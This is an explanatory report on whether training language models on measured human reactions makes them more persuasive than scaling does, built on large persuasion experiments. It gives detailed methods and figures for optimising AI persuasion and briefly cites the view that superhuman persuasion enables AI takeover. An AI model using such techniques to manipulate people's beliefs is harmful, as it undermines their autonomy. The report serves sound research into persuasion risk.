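# Does training AI on live human reactions make it more persuasive than scaling does?

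## What are the two routes to a more persuasive AI?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from enormous amounts of text. Researchers have found that chatbots can shift people's opinions on public policy, and advertisers use language models to write copy that draws more clicks. A developer who wants a more persuasive model can build a bigger one and expect its persuasiveness to improve along with its other abilities. The developer can instead show the model's messages to people, measure their reactions, and use the measurements to choose or produce better messages.

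Which route works better affects who will have the advantage. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults partly to find out. They reason that if persuasiveness rises quickly with model size, power will concentrate among those who control the largest models. If targeted training matters more, even small open models, many of which run on a laptop, could become strong persuaders, available to propagandists and fraudsters as well as honest campaigns. But training on reactions requires access to people, which is also scarce. A platform with hundreds of millions of users collects reactions in the course of its business, while a small campaign has to buy them. Anyone with an audience can therefore compete on this route, but those with the largest audiences have an advantage. The stakes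 may go beyond elections and advertising. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, argues that superhuman persuasion is a key capability in many of the earliest routes to an AI takeover.

### Measuring persuasion

Suppose researchers randomly split 2,000 people into two groups of 1,000, and only the first group chats with a model that argues for cheaper bus fares. Everyone then rates their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100. The first (treatment) group averages 58 and the second (control) group averages 50. The persuasive effect is the treatment mean minus the control mean, 58 − 50 = 8 percentage points (pp). Comparing each person's answers before and after the chat would be less reliable, because people often answer differently the second time whatever happened in between, and researchers need a control group to measure that drift and subtract it.

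An effect of 8pp is an average. Everyone may have moved by eight points, or a tenth of the group by eighty, so it does not mean that eight people in a hundred switched sides. The effect also depends on what the control group did. In the experiments of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, the control group had no persuasive conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beats even champion debaters in text chats. Its control group talked to ChatGPT about something non-political, which also removes any effect of simply chatting with a machine.

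Advertising researchers tend to report relative changes in click-through rate, the share of ad views that lead to a click. A rise from 3.0% to 3.3% is a relative improvement of 10%, or 0.3 percentage points. Neither number measures how many points of attitude change the ad produced.

### Scale, post-training and the closed loop

Scale here means the amount of computation used in a model's general training, before any specialised training. Researchers measure it in arithmetic operations. For models whose details are public, the total is about six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model, also called weights) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The smallest model that Hackenburg and colleagues tested had half a billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10²¹ operations. The largest, xAI's Grok-3,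 took an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶, so the range covers nearly five orders of magnitude (tenfold increases). Scale can be counted, but it is narrower than capability, which better data or algorithms can also improve.

Post-training is the training that follows the general phase and shapes how a model behaves. A gain in persuasiveness from post-training is evidence for the feedback route only if the training used measurements of how people reacted. Companies post-train their models to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse dangerous requests, and this can change how persuasive the models are as a side effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, of roughly equal scale, differed clearly in persuasiveness, but outsiders do not know which part of OpenAI's training made the difference.

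Closed-loop optimization is the fullest version of that route. The operator produces messages, measures how people react, changes the next messages to raise that measure, and repeats the cycle. *NextAds* (2026) proposes a video advertising system that would keep making and refining ads while it serves them, using feedback as it comes in, rather than picking from a pool of finished videos. Many systems that learn from human reactions complete the cycle only once. Their developers gather data, train on it and release the result. Hackenburg and colleagues did the same with their persuasion training, so their results are a test of feedback but not of a continuous loop.

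### Four kinds of feedback

The point at which reactions enter the process affects what a system can learn. "Live" below means reactions to the system's current messages steer what it does next. "Logged" means the system learns from reactions recorded earlier, with no new people tested in between.

| Kind of feedback | What changes | Reactions it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among fixed messages | Which message people see | Live |
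| Re-ranking candidate replies | Which of the model's drafts goes out | Logged, in the main examples |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's weights | Mostly logged, live in some systems |
| Adapting within a conversation | The next reply to the same person | Live, from that person only |

Choosing among fixed messages is the oldest of these. In an A/B test, the advertiser shows different versions to random groups and compares the results. A bandit algorithm is more efficient because it sends more traffic to the versions that are doing well while still trying the others. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes a system at Meta in which a language model, whose weights stay fixed, rewrites human-written ads. A second model ranks the rewrites, and the first uses the ranking to rewrite them once more. A live test then compares the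 candidates, 50 of them in the main experiment, to find the best one, but it can't write a better ad.

Re-ranking selects the chatbot's replies during the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations in which they had measured people's opinions before and after. The model predicts belief change from the text of a conversation so far. At every turn of a new conversation, the chatbot drafted 12 or 20 possible replies, the reward model scored them, and the person saw only the highest-scoring one. This is called best-of-k selection, where k is the number of drafts. The chatbot's weights never change, and what a user says doesn't improve replies in later conversations. The method predates the persuasion research. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used a reward model to reject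 dull replies on the Chai companion app, to keep users talking. They left for future work a version that would repeatedly retrain the reward model and the chatbot in turn on new conversations.

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights so that replies with a higher reward become more likely. Despite the name, the model usually does not learn by trial and error on real people. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an ad-writing model for Meta that was trained on past click data. During training the model tried out new ad texts, but a reward model scored them and no Facebook user saw them. The paper calls this a single round of offline learning and describes online learning, with real-time feedback, as a further step. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports similar training on the "Love"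 reactions that chatbot users leave on messages. Both projects then ran large live A/B tests, but only to measure whether the training had worked.

Live weight updates exist at scale. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) describes a model at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, that serves more than 400 million users and keeps learning from their behaviour in real time. However, that model only chooses which existing ads to show. Learning from live reactions is harder when a system has to create the message. *AgenticGen* (2026), which describes a generator of video ads for TikTok, treats learning from delivery results as necessary but rejects direct online reinforcement learning as the way to do it.

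The remaining kind needs no training. A chatbot reads a person's live reaction, such as an objection, and responds to it, but retains nothing from the exchange once the conversation ends. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with two OpenAI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Not all of that advantage can be credited to adaptation, because a conversation averaging seven turns also delivers more material and holds attention for longer. Giving the model extra information about the person added only 0.43 percentage points on average, which hints that tailoring is a small part of the advantage, although the conversation itself already gives the model some information about the person. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, says that dialogue gives a model chances to adapt, and that these can strengthen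 persuasion under the right conditions but do not guarantee it.

### Three predictions about training on people

Arguments about AI persuasion on internet forums often depend on whether anyone can get good enough feedback. The most bullish prediction is that a company would produce a super-persuader if it trained a model to persuade a large population of real users, for instance to earn commission on the products it recommends. On this view, the missing piece is a training environment in which the model cannot raise its reward through tricks that leave people unpersuaded. Simulated users would help only up to a point, since a model can learn to exploit flaws in a simulation that humans do not share. Under the same prediction, less than $100 of computing per person, including a share of the training cost, should be enough to persuade a substantial fraction of people.

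A more sceptical prediction is that AI could remain socially weak even when it is very advanced in other respects, because it gets too little practice at influencing people. Current models learn about people from text and from training against models of human preferences. That may teach a model to predict what someone will do without teaching it how to make them do something else. Practice would require either hiring a great many people, which may be too expensive, or using a cheaper substitute, such as persuading other AIs, which may not work well enough. The prediction could be wrong if general intelligence brings social skill with it, or if a model can persuade without much social skill because it has more information. There is some support for the second possibility, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims.

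Others go further and hold that nobody can measure at scale how persuasive a given reply was, so nobody can train for it. They reject reach on social media as a substitute measure, and they don't think general training makes models more persuasive as a side effect. They point to what they see as a lack of progress since about GPT-4o, which came out in 2024.

The claim that measurement is impossible is false if taken literally, since each of the 56,283 conversations behind the reward model came with a measured change of opinion. The weaker claim that measurement is expensive still holds, because survey participants cost money and a single changed answer is a noisy signal. This weaker claim is close to the more sceptical prediction. Reactions from ordinary use are cheaper to collect, and OpenAI has already trained on them, adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in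 an April 2025 update of GPT-4o. But a thumbs-up records approval, and people can approve of a reply that didn't change their beliefs. The disagreement is over whether cheap reactions teach a model to persuade and, if they don't, how much a limited budget of expensive ones can achieve.

### What "far stronger" would have to mean

A developer can combine the two routes. Hackenburg and colleagues used the same reward model to choose among replies from a small Llama model (Llama is Meta's open family), a Llama model about fifty times its size, and commercial models including GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. The gains from the two routes may not add up. Re-ranking helped the commercial models less, possibly because their drafts resemble one another and leave the reward model less to choose from. The small model also relied on a large one, because the reward model that picked its replies was a version of GPT-4o.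 Someone repeating the experiment on a laptop would still need access to a large model, or a smaller reward model that works as well.

Since the routes mix, a fair comparison has to hold one fixed while the other varies, and it needs a common yardstick. Hackenburg and colleagues supply one. Across all their models, persuasion rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of scale:

gain in pp ≈ 1.59 × log₁₀(new computation ÷ old computation)

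The version of Hackenburg and colleagues' paper accepted by *Science* reports a persuasive effect of 10.6 percentage points (pp) for the leading models of early 2025. Ten times the computation would add 1.59pp, and a hundred times would add 3.19pp. Feedback should therefore be called "stronger" than scale only if training on people's reactions adds more than about 1.6pp to the same model on the same outcome, and "far stronger" only if it adds more than about 3.2pp. By the same formula, a 5pp gain from feedback would match the gain from a roughly 1,400-fold increase in computation.

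The bar is imprecise. The 95% interval for the slope is 1.07 to 2.13pp, so the gain from a hundredfold increase in scale could be anywhere from about 2.1 to 4.3pp, and a 3pp gain from feedback would not clearly pass or fail. Among the commercial models alone, the slope was only 0.32pp and could not be distinguished from zero, so the bar may overstate the gain from scale at the top end. The test also leaves out cost. A 1pp gain from feedback would fail it, but could still matter a great deal if a small organisation could afford the feedback training but not ten times the computation.

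Both gains must be measured on the same outcome, which is the condition people most easily forget. They have to come from the same sort of participants, answering the same sort of questions, against the same sort of control group, and the people who test the trained model must not be the ones whose reactions trained it. A higher score from the reward model does not count, because it only predicts persuasion. A rise in clicks does not count either, because clicks can't be converted into points of attitude change. To compare the routes on clicks, someone would have to give models of different scales the same advertising task and measure how the click-through rate rises with scale. Without that comparison, ad experiments can establish that feedback works, and how well, but not that it beats scale.

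## How much more persuasive do models become as they grow?

The gain of 1.59pp per tenfold increase in computation comes from experiments in which people conversed with models. Some of the same researchers had already measured the effect of size in a simpler setting where people read one message and didn't reply. They concluded that making models even larger would make them only slightly more persuasive.

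### Single messages

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 language models write 720 messages on ten American policy issues. The study appeared in a journal the next year as *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. In April and May 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 25,982 American adults to three groups. One read a message of roughly 150 to 250 words from one of the models, another read a message of the same length by a human researcher, and the control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the policy.

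To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave all the open models the same short training in following instructions. Where they could, they also compared models from a single family, which share a design and training text. Two commercial models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, represented the frontier at the time. Their developers keep the sizes secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each. Assuming a trillion or more gave similar results.

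A message from a model of average size (37.9 billion parameters) moved readers by 5.77pp. Persuasion rose in a straight line with the natural logarithm of the number of parameters, by 1.26pp per unit, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.87pp. A tenfold increase in parameters is 2.303 units on that scale, so:

gain per tenfold increase in parameters ≈ 1.26 × 2.303 ≈ 2.9pp

Returns diminish on such a curve because each equal gain requires ten times as many parameters as the last. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion adds only as much as going from 1 billion to 10 billion. But a logarithmic curve never goes flat, and 2.9pp is half the effect of an average model, so the curve alone does not show that growth is nearly finished.

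That conclusion depends on two further results. In head-to-head comparisons, a few models with only 7 to 13 billion parameters did about as well as the two commercial ones. The researchers also looked for what larger models did differently by scoring the messages for length, variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty, and moral and emotional language. They scored "task completion" too, meaning whether the message was legible, stayed on the issue and argued for its assigned side.

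Only task completion reliably predicted persuasion. Models that scored 2 or less out of 3 had no estimated effect on readers, and persuasion rose steeply between scores of 2.5 and 3. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, the effect of size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. Both commercial models already scored 3. Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, concludes that a model which can write a solid, relevant 200-word argument gains little from being made bigger.

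This is convincing for weak models, since a model that wanders off the subject won't persuade anyone, and larger models wander less. It is less convincing for strong models, because the best ones already score full marks on the test, so it can't measure further improvement or show that such improvement wouldn't matter. The researchers had not preregistered this analysis, and size and task completion rise together so closely that a regression will have difficulty separating their effects. They also point out that they did not train any model for persuasion, so the ceiling they estimate could be higher for models trained to persuade.

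### Conversations

The experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* gave the models more opportunity to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues had British adults discuss one of 707 political positions with a model for 2 to 10 turns. Participants could leave after the second turn without losing their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The model argued for the position using a strategy picked at random from eight, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or supplying facts.

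To study scale, the researchers compared 17 models. They trained some of the open ones for conversation themselves, using the same 100,000 example dialogues each time. The rest came with whatever post-training their developers had given them. The version that *Science* accepted gives these results:

| Models compared | Gain per tenfold increase in computation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | +1.59pp | 1.07 to 2.13 |
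| Open models with identical post-training | +1.83pp | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | +0.32pp | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The middle row is the best available estimate of the effect of scale alone. Its models span a roughly 5,000-fold range of computation, from a Qwen model (Qwen is Alibaba's open family) with half a billion parameters to a Llama model with 405 billion, and the line rises by nearly 7pp across that range. Scale therefore makes a large difference when choosing between a tiny model and a big one, but a small one for a developer who already has a big model and is deciding whether to pay for another tenfold increase in computation.

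Single messages gained roughly as much from scale as conversations did, or more, although Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that conversations may gain more. The single-message slope was 2.9pp per tenfold increase in parameters, not computation. If developers lengthen the training text in proportion to the model, ten times the parameters take a hundred times the computation, and the slope is about 1.45pp per tenfold increase in computation. If they keep the text the same length, the slope stays at 2.9pp. This comparison is rough because the studies used different countries, issues and models, and because models too weak to finish the task probably steepened the single-message curve.

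### Why the developers' own models don't fit the line

The interval around the 0.32pp figure includes both zero and the full effect found among the open models, so the figure doesn't show that returns to scale have run out at the frontier. The pattern does seem weaker there, because the difference between the two groups' slopes is statistically distinguishable from zero. The most likely reason is post-training, which varies between developers.

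OpenAI's GPT-4o had an effect of 8.62pp in its August 2024 version and 11.76pp in its March 2025 version, at about the same scale. GPT-4.5, with an estimated five and a half times the computation, reached 10.51pp, and Grok-3, with about twelve times, reached 9.05pp. Both larger models were more persuasive than the older GPT-4o but less persuasive than the newer one, so the apparent effect of scale depends on which version they are compared with. In a direct test, the two versions of GPT-4o were 3.50pp apart, more than the 3.19pp that the overall line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation.

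The computation figures are uncertain too. Those for the leading commercial models are outside estimates, mostly from the research organisation Epoch AI. The GPT-4.5 estimate is based on industry insiders' remarks that the model took about ten times as much computation as GPT-4. The developers' models also span a range of only about 360-fold, narrower than that of the open models, so an error in one model's figure distorts the slope more.

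The controlled comparisons also don't include the largest models. The biggest model with uniform post-training, the 405-billion-parameter Llama, took about as much computation to train as GPT-4o. The predictions for models ten or a hundred times beyond the frontier therefore extend the trend into a range where the only data come from models with different and unknown post-training. These predictions are reasonable guesses, but they could be too high or too low.

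When the paper came out in December 2025, the University of Oxford (2025) listed among its key findings that model size isn't the main driver of persuasion. That ranking is fair, because the choice of prompt and the kind of post-training each made more difference than a tenfold increase in scale. Size still has some effect, though, since the interval for the controlled models lies well above zero.

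### AI against expert persuaders

The comparison with champion debaters, which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) first released in June as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, brings in newer models. It consists of four preregistered experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The first three experiments dealt with ten British policy questions, among them whether to keep the monarchy and whether to legalise assisted suicide. The human persuaders came from very different backgrounds:

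| Human persuaders | Preparation | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | None | 4.7pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues seven days ahead | 6.9pp |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2pp |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | Chose the issues; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3pp |
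| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7pp |

The AI systems had an effect of about 13pp. Their lead ranged from 4.1pp over the coached debaters to 8.2pp over the random workers, and it held on all ten issues. No individual human persuader's estimated effect reached the AI average. Weak financial incentives don't explain the gap, because the best performers in most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they did against the AI.

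The coaching gave people the kind of feedback that this report compares with scaling. Each debater could reread their earlier conversations, see how far each one had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages with about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0pp, which the researchers could not distinguish from no change. However, each debater had only about twenty past conversations to learn from, so the result does not show that a model with tens of thousands would learn as slowly.

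Making the AI reply more slowly and briefly did close the gap. In the first experiment, the debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. The researchers then added a version of the AI that had to wait about as long as a debater and write about as little. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1pp to 0.0pp (interval −1.7 to 1.6pp). It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, which fits the researchers' view that the AI is more persuasive because it supplies more information.

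The AI's victory over debaters is limited evidence about whether models become more persuasive as they grow, because its arguments were no more effective than a coached debater's when it wrote at a human pace. Even small or old language models write faster than people, so speed alone can't explain why one model would out-persuade another. A more capable model may well make better use of its 294 words, but the experiment compared fast writers with slow ones. When models and humans wrote to the same length in the single-message study, no model was significantly more persuasive than the humans either.

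In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. In the June version of the paper, the canvassers raised donations by 6.4 percentage points of the bonus relative to the control group, and the AI raised them by 17.2 points, nearly three times as much. The donations came out of a small sum that people had just been given, so they may be a poor guide to larger gifts.

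A revision in November added a follow-up survey, which the researchers sent out in September 2026. The typical participant answered it ten months after the conversation in the first two experiments and about five months after in the others. By then, the effects on opinion had shrunk substantially for both AI and human persuaders, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. They had not preregistered the follow-up.

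### Did these models learn to persuade, and are the newer ones better?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used six commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. They describe prompting these models but don't describe training them to persuade. They prompted the models to lead with information on the policy questions, and for the donations they prompted Opus 4.6 to explain what a gift would concretely achieve. So a developer can make a model more persuasive than elite debaters in a text chat without training it on measured changes in people's views.

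Feedback did play some part, however. The Levers experiments measured people's reactions to eight strategies, and the information prompt did best. Choosing a prompt this way is a crude form of learning from people, and it is easy to copy, since anyone can paste a prompt into any model. But the researchers have published only 24 example transcripts, under a policy of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that funded the work. They cite privacy and the risk that someone could use transcripts labelled with their persuasive effects to train a persuasion model.

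It is harder to establish whether newer models persuade better. The paper describes Opus 4.6, one of the newer models tested, as the consistently best-performing model in the earlier experiments, which also included GPT-4o. This is some evidence that models have become more persuasive since GPT-4o, but it doesn't show by how much or why. Opus 4.6 also differs from GPT-4o in its developer and post-training. The developer seems to matter in its own right. Across seven recent models in other survey experiments, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, and a prompt to use information made the Claude and Grok models more persuasive but the GPT model much less so.

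The difference between the 13pp of these models and the 10.6pp of the leading models of early 2025 can't be treated as a year's progress, because the experiments were too different. All the models in the later policy experiments used the information prompt, which was 2.29pp more persuasive than a basic prompt in the Levers experiments. That alone could account for most of the gap. The later conversations also lasted longer, at a median of 14 minutes. And the debaters chose the issues on which they expected to be most persuasive, which may have made it easier for the AI to persuade people too.

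### Larger models and more capable models

The claim that larger models gain little in persuasiveness is different from the claim that more capable models gain little, because developers can improve a model without making it larger. For a while, developers improved models mostly by making them larger, so the two claims were roughly equivalent.

Better training methods, more than extra computation, have driven the recent growth in what models can do, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic has since clarified that this total includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*.

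Grok-3 took an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in general training alone, and it was one of the less persuasive large models in the Levers experiments. Opus 4.6 may have taken less than a quarter as much. Anthropic's statement places most of its 2026 models below the compute threshold, and Vladimir Nesov guesses, in a reply to backslashN, that Opus 4.6 is one of them.

The formula behind the 1.59pp slope was never meant to forecast the effect of better training methods. If a company finds a better method and gets a more capable model from the same computation, the formula predicts no gain in persuasion, because the ratio of new computation to old is 1. Persuasion could therefore rise a lot each year even if the gain per tenfold increase in computation is small.

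One way around the problem could be to measure general training by its result, using pretraining loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Loss falls whether the improvement comes from more computation or from better methods. But as Kaplan points out, it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, during which models learn much of what makes them useful. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, uses published figures to compare GPT-4o with o3, a later OpenAI model. The two have about the same loss, but they score 127 and 149 on an index of general capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

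*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. All the models in the Levers experiments date from before that change. But OpenAI measures this loss on text from its own codebase, and a model that gets much better at predicting code may not get much better at persuading people.

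A more capable model is not necessarily more persuasive. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces figures from Kaplan's article in which GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o and scores 137 on the capability index, ten points higher. Yet the March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat GPT-4.5 on persuasiveness by more than a point. The index gives one score for GPT-4o, which had several versions, so the mismatch may be smaller than it looks. Even so, it suggests that developers can change how persuasive a model is without making it much smarter, or make it smarter without much effect on its persuasiveness.

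The evidence is therefore fairly good for the first claim, that each tenfold increase in computation adds one or two points, at least for models up to the size of GPT-4o. Researchers have hardly tested the second claim. They could do so by comparing GPT-4o and o3, whose general training produced nearly the same loss but whose capability scores are far apart. Using the same prompt, issues and control group for both would show whether the more capable model changes people's views more. The Levers experiments included GPT-4o but not o3.

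## How much does training on measured changes of mind add?

Hackenburg and colleagues tested feedback as well as scale in the Levers experiments. They found that using a reward model to choose replies made open models a good deal more persuasive, but the leading commercial models only a little more so.

### How the training worked

The reward model was trained on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, which ran in December 2024 and January 2025. The paper's main text describes these as conversations with GPT-4o, but the experiment included only about 33,000 persuasive conversations with that model. The supplement describes them as the experiment's complete chat data, which fits the numbers better. If the supplement is right, the reward model was also trained on conversations with much weaker models.

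To train the reward model, a version of GPT-4o, the researchers cut every conversation into overlapping pieces consisting of the first turn, the first two turns, and so on. From each piece, the model had to predict how much the person's opinion would have changed by the end of the conversation. It also had to predict the person's next message, whether they had given the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation for qualities such as enjoyment and empathy. The researchers added these side tasks only to keep the model from memorising its training data. Predicting opinion change is hard because a conversation of seven turns has only one final opinion score, so the model has to learn from thousands of examples which kinds of reply contribute to the change.

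A simple formula shows what limits best-of-k selection, in which the reward model picks one of k drafts at every turn. Suppose the drafts' true persuasiveness follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of r with it. Then:

average gain from sending the top-scoring draft ≈ r × s × m(k)

Here m(k) is how far above the mean the best of k random draws from a standard bell curve lies, on average. It is about 1.63 for 12 drafts, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100, so writing more drafts soon stops being worthwhile. A better reward model raises r, but if a chatbot's drafts all make much the same argument, s is close to zero and choosing among them adds little, even with a perfect reward model.

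The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example conversations. To find good examples, they discarded the conversations of the six weakest models. For the rest, they predicted each person's final opinion from their starting opinion, their background and the issue, and kept the quarter of conversations in which the final opinion most exceeded the prediction. They then trained two Llama models on 9,270 of these conversations.

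### What the training added

The table shows persuasive effects in percentage points, without imitation training. The rows with 12 drafts come from the second experiment and those with 20 from the third.

| Model | Drafts per turn | Without reward model | With reward model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 12 | 5.93 | 8.97 | +3.04 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 12 | 7.64 | 9.76 | +2.12 |
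| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12 | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 20 | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| Grok-3 | 20 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 20 | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |

Chance could shift a single row by a point or more, so the averages are more informative. Across the two Llama models, with and without imitation training, the reward model added 2.32pp (95% interval: 1.89 to 2.75pp). Across the commercial models, it added 0.63pp (0.21 to 1.05pp).

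In the paper's abstract, the gain from post-training is "as much as 51%". That is the result for the small Llama model in the table's top row, which went from about 6pp to about 9pp (3.04 ÷ 5.93 = 51%). The gain was 28% for the large Llama model and about 6% on average for the commercial models, so the 51% is the largest gain and comes from the weakest model in the table. It still matters, because the reward model made a small open model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In their July 2025 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues call the small model "as or more persuasive", but a tie is the safer reading because the two models' intervals overlap almost completely.

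The commercial models gained nothing measurable in the second experiment (−0.08pp) and 0.80pp in the third. The larger number of drafts in the third experiment can't account for much of the difference, since by the formula above it should raise the gain by only about 15%. Chance is a better explanation, because the second experiment had fewer than a quarter as many conversations with these models, and its interval of −1.05 to 0.88pp includes 0.80pp.

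The commercial models gained much less than the open ones. The researchers' explanation is that the commercial models' drafts resemble one another, which means a smaller s in the formula. If so, the reward model may predict well what persuades people but rarely get a draft that uses it. The table counts against another possible explanation, that people will only move so far and the best models are already close to that limit. GPT-3.5 and the older GPT-4o were far from any limit and gained little or nothing, while the two most persuasive models gained the most in the third experiment.

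Imitation added 0.26pp, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero, and models with both kinds of training did about as well as those with the reward model alone. A likely reason is that a large change of opinion after one conversation is poor evidence that the conversation was good. Some people were about to change their minds anyway, or moved the slider carelessly, and the top quarter of results includes many of these cases. A reward model also learns from the unsuccessful conversations, so it can average out some of this randomness.

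### In units of computation

Dividing a gain by the gain per tenfold increase in computation shows how many tenfold increases would have had the same effect. For the open models, the right divisor is the 1.83pp slope among models with identical post-training:

2.32 ÷ 1.83 ≈ 1.27 tenfold increases, or 10^1.27 ≈ 19 times the computation

Both numbers in the division are uncertain, and combining the low end of one interval with the high end of the other gives anything from about 7 to about 86 times. In the second experiment, the large Llama model, which took about 51 times as much computation to train as the small one, was 1.71pp more persuasive when neither used the reward model. Adding the reward model made the small one 3.04pp more persuasive, enough to overtake the large one without it. In the first experiment, which used a different mix of issues, the gap between the two sizes was twice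 as wide, at 3.46pp. Feedback therefore increased the small model's persuasiveness at least about as much as a fiftyfold increase in computation did.

This comparison of effects leaves out costs. Choosing each reply from 12 drafts means generating 84 drafts in a seven-turn conversation and having the reward model, a version of GPT-4o, score each one. A larger model also costs more to run, but the developer has to pay for the reward model in every conversation, in addition to the cost of collecting its training data.

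For the commercial models, matching the 0.63pp gain from feedback would take about 2.5 times the computation, based on the overall slope of 1.59pp per tenfold increase (0.63 ÷ 1.59 ≈ 0.40 tenfold increases). This figure is uncertain because the slope comes mostly from the open models. Among models with their developers' own post-training, the estimated slope was 0.32pp, so the same gain would take about 93 times the computation. That slope could also be zero, in which case extra computation could not match any gain from feedback.

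The thresholds set at the start were about 1.6pp for "stronger" than scale and 3.2pp for "far stronger". Feedback was stronger than scale for the open models, but not far stronger. For the commercial models it met neither threshold, since the top of the interval is 1.05pp. Feedback added fewer percentage points to the commercial models than to the open ones, although scale may not be adding much there either.

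The largest gain from post-training among commercial models was the 3.50pp between the two versions of GPT-4o. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, cites this gap and the small Llama model's improvement as evidence that post-training matters more than scale. That is true of post-training in general, but the GPT-4o gap can't be credited to learning from people's reactions. OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed, and nothing shows that it trained either version on changes of opinion. Even the update that rewarded thumbs-up ratings came after the newer version in the experiment.

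### How hard a test of feedback was this?

A company with a live product could do much more with people's reactions than Hackenburg and colleagues did. They trained their reward model on logged conversations. Before the third experiment began, the second had produced thousands more conversations, in which the reward model selected the replies, and had measured how people's opinions changed. This data could have shown where the replies it scored highest had failed to persuade anyone. But the researchers describe no retraining on it, and the third experiment used a reward model fitted to the original data.

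The reward model could only choose among the chatbot's drafts, so it could not add a persuasive argument that none of them contained. All the drafts at a given turn also followed the same randomly assigned strategy. If the chatbot was told to tell stories, the reward model could pick the best story but could not switch to statistics, even though the fact-based strategy was the most effective. Two of the other strategies did worse than simply telling the chatbot to be persuasive.

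For this last reason, the researchers call their result "likely a lower bound" on what a reward model can do. They expect better results from one that can choose across strategies, because the drafts would then differ more. This argument is sound, especially for the commercial models, whose drafts seem to vary too little. But part of the extra gain would come from the reward model learning to prefer factual replies, and a developer can already get those by asking for facts in the prompt, which added 2.29pp. It would be more useful to know how much feedback adds to a strong model that already has the best prompt. The average gain over all eight prompts was 0.63pp, which gives little reason to expect a large gain there. A repeated loop that also changes the model's weights might do better, but these experiments don't show by how much.

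Two features of the design could instead have made the reward model look better than it is. Its training data included people's reactions to arguments about all 697 political positions used in the later experiments, so how well it would do on a new issue is unknown. Many people also took part more than once, so the 76,977 participants in the three experiments were only 42,357 different individuals. Random assignment within each experiment keeps the comparison with unaided models fair, and a reward model is unlikely to have learned much about particular people. The overlap in issues is a more serious concern for anyone hoping to apply the method to a new campaign.

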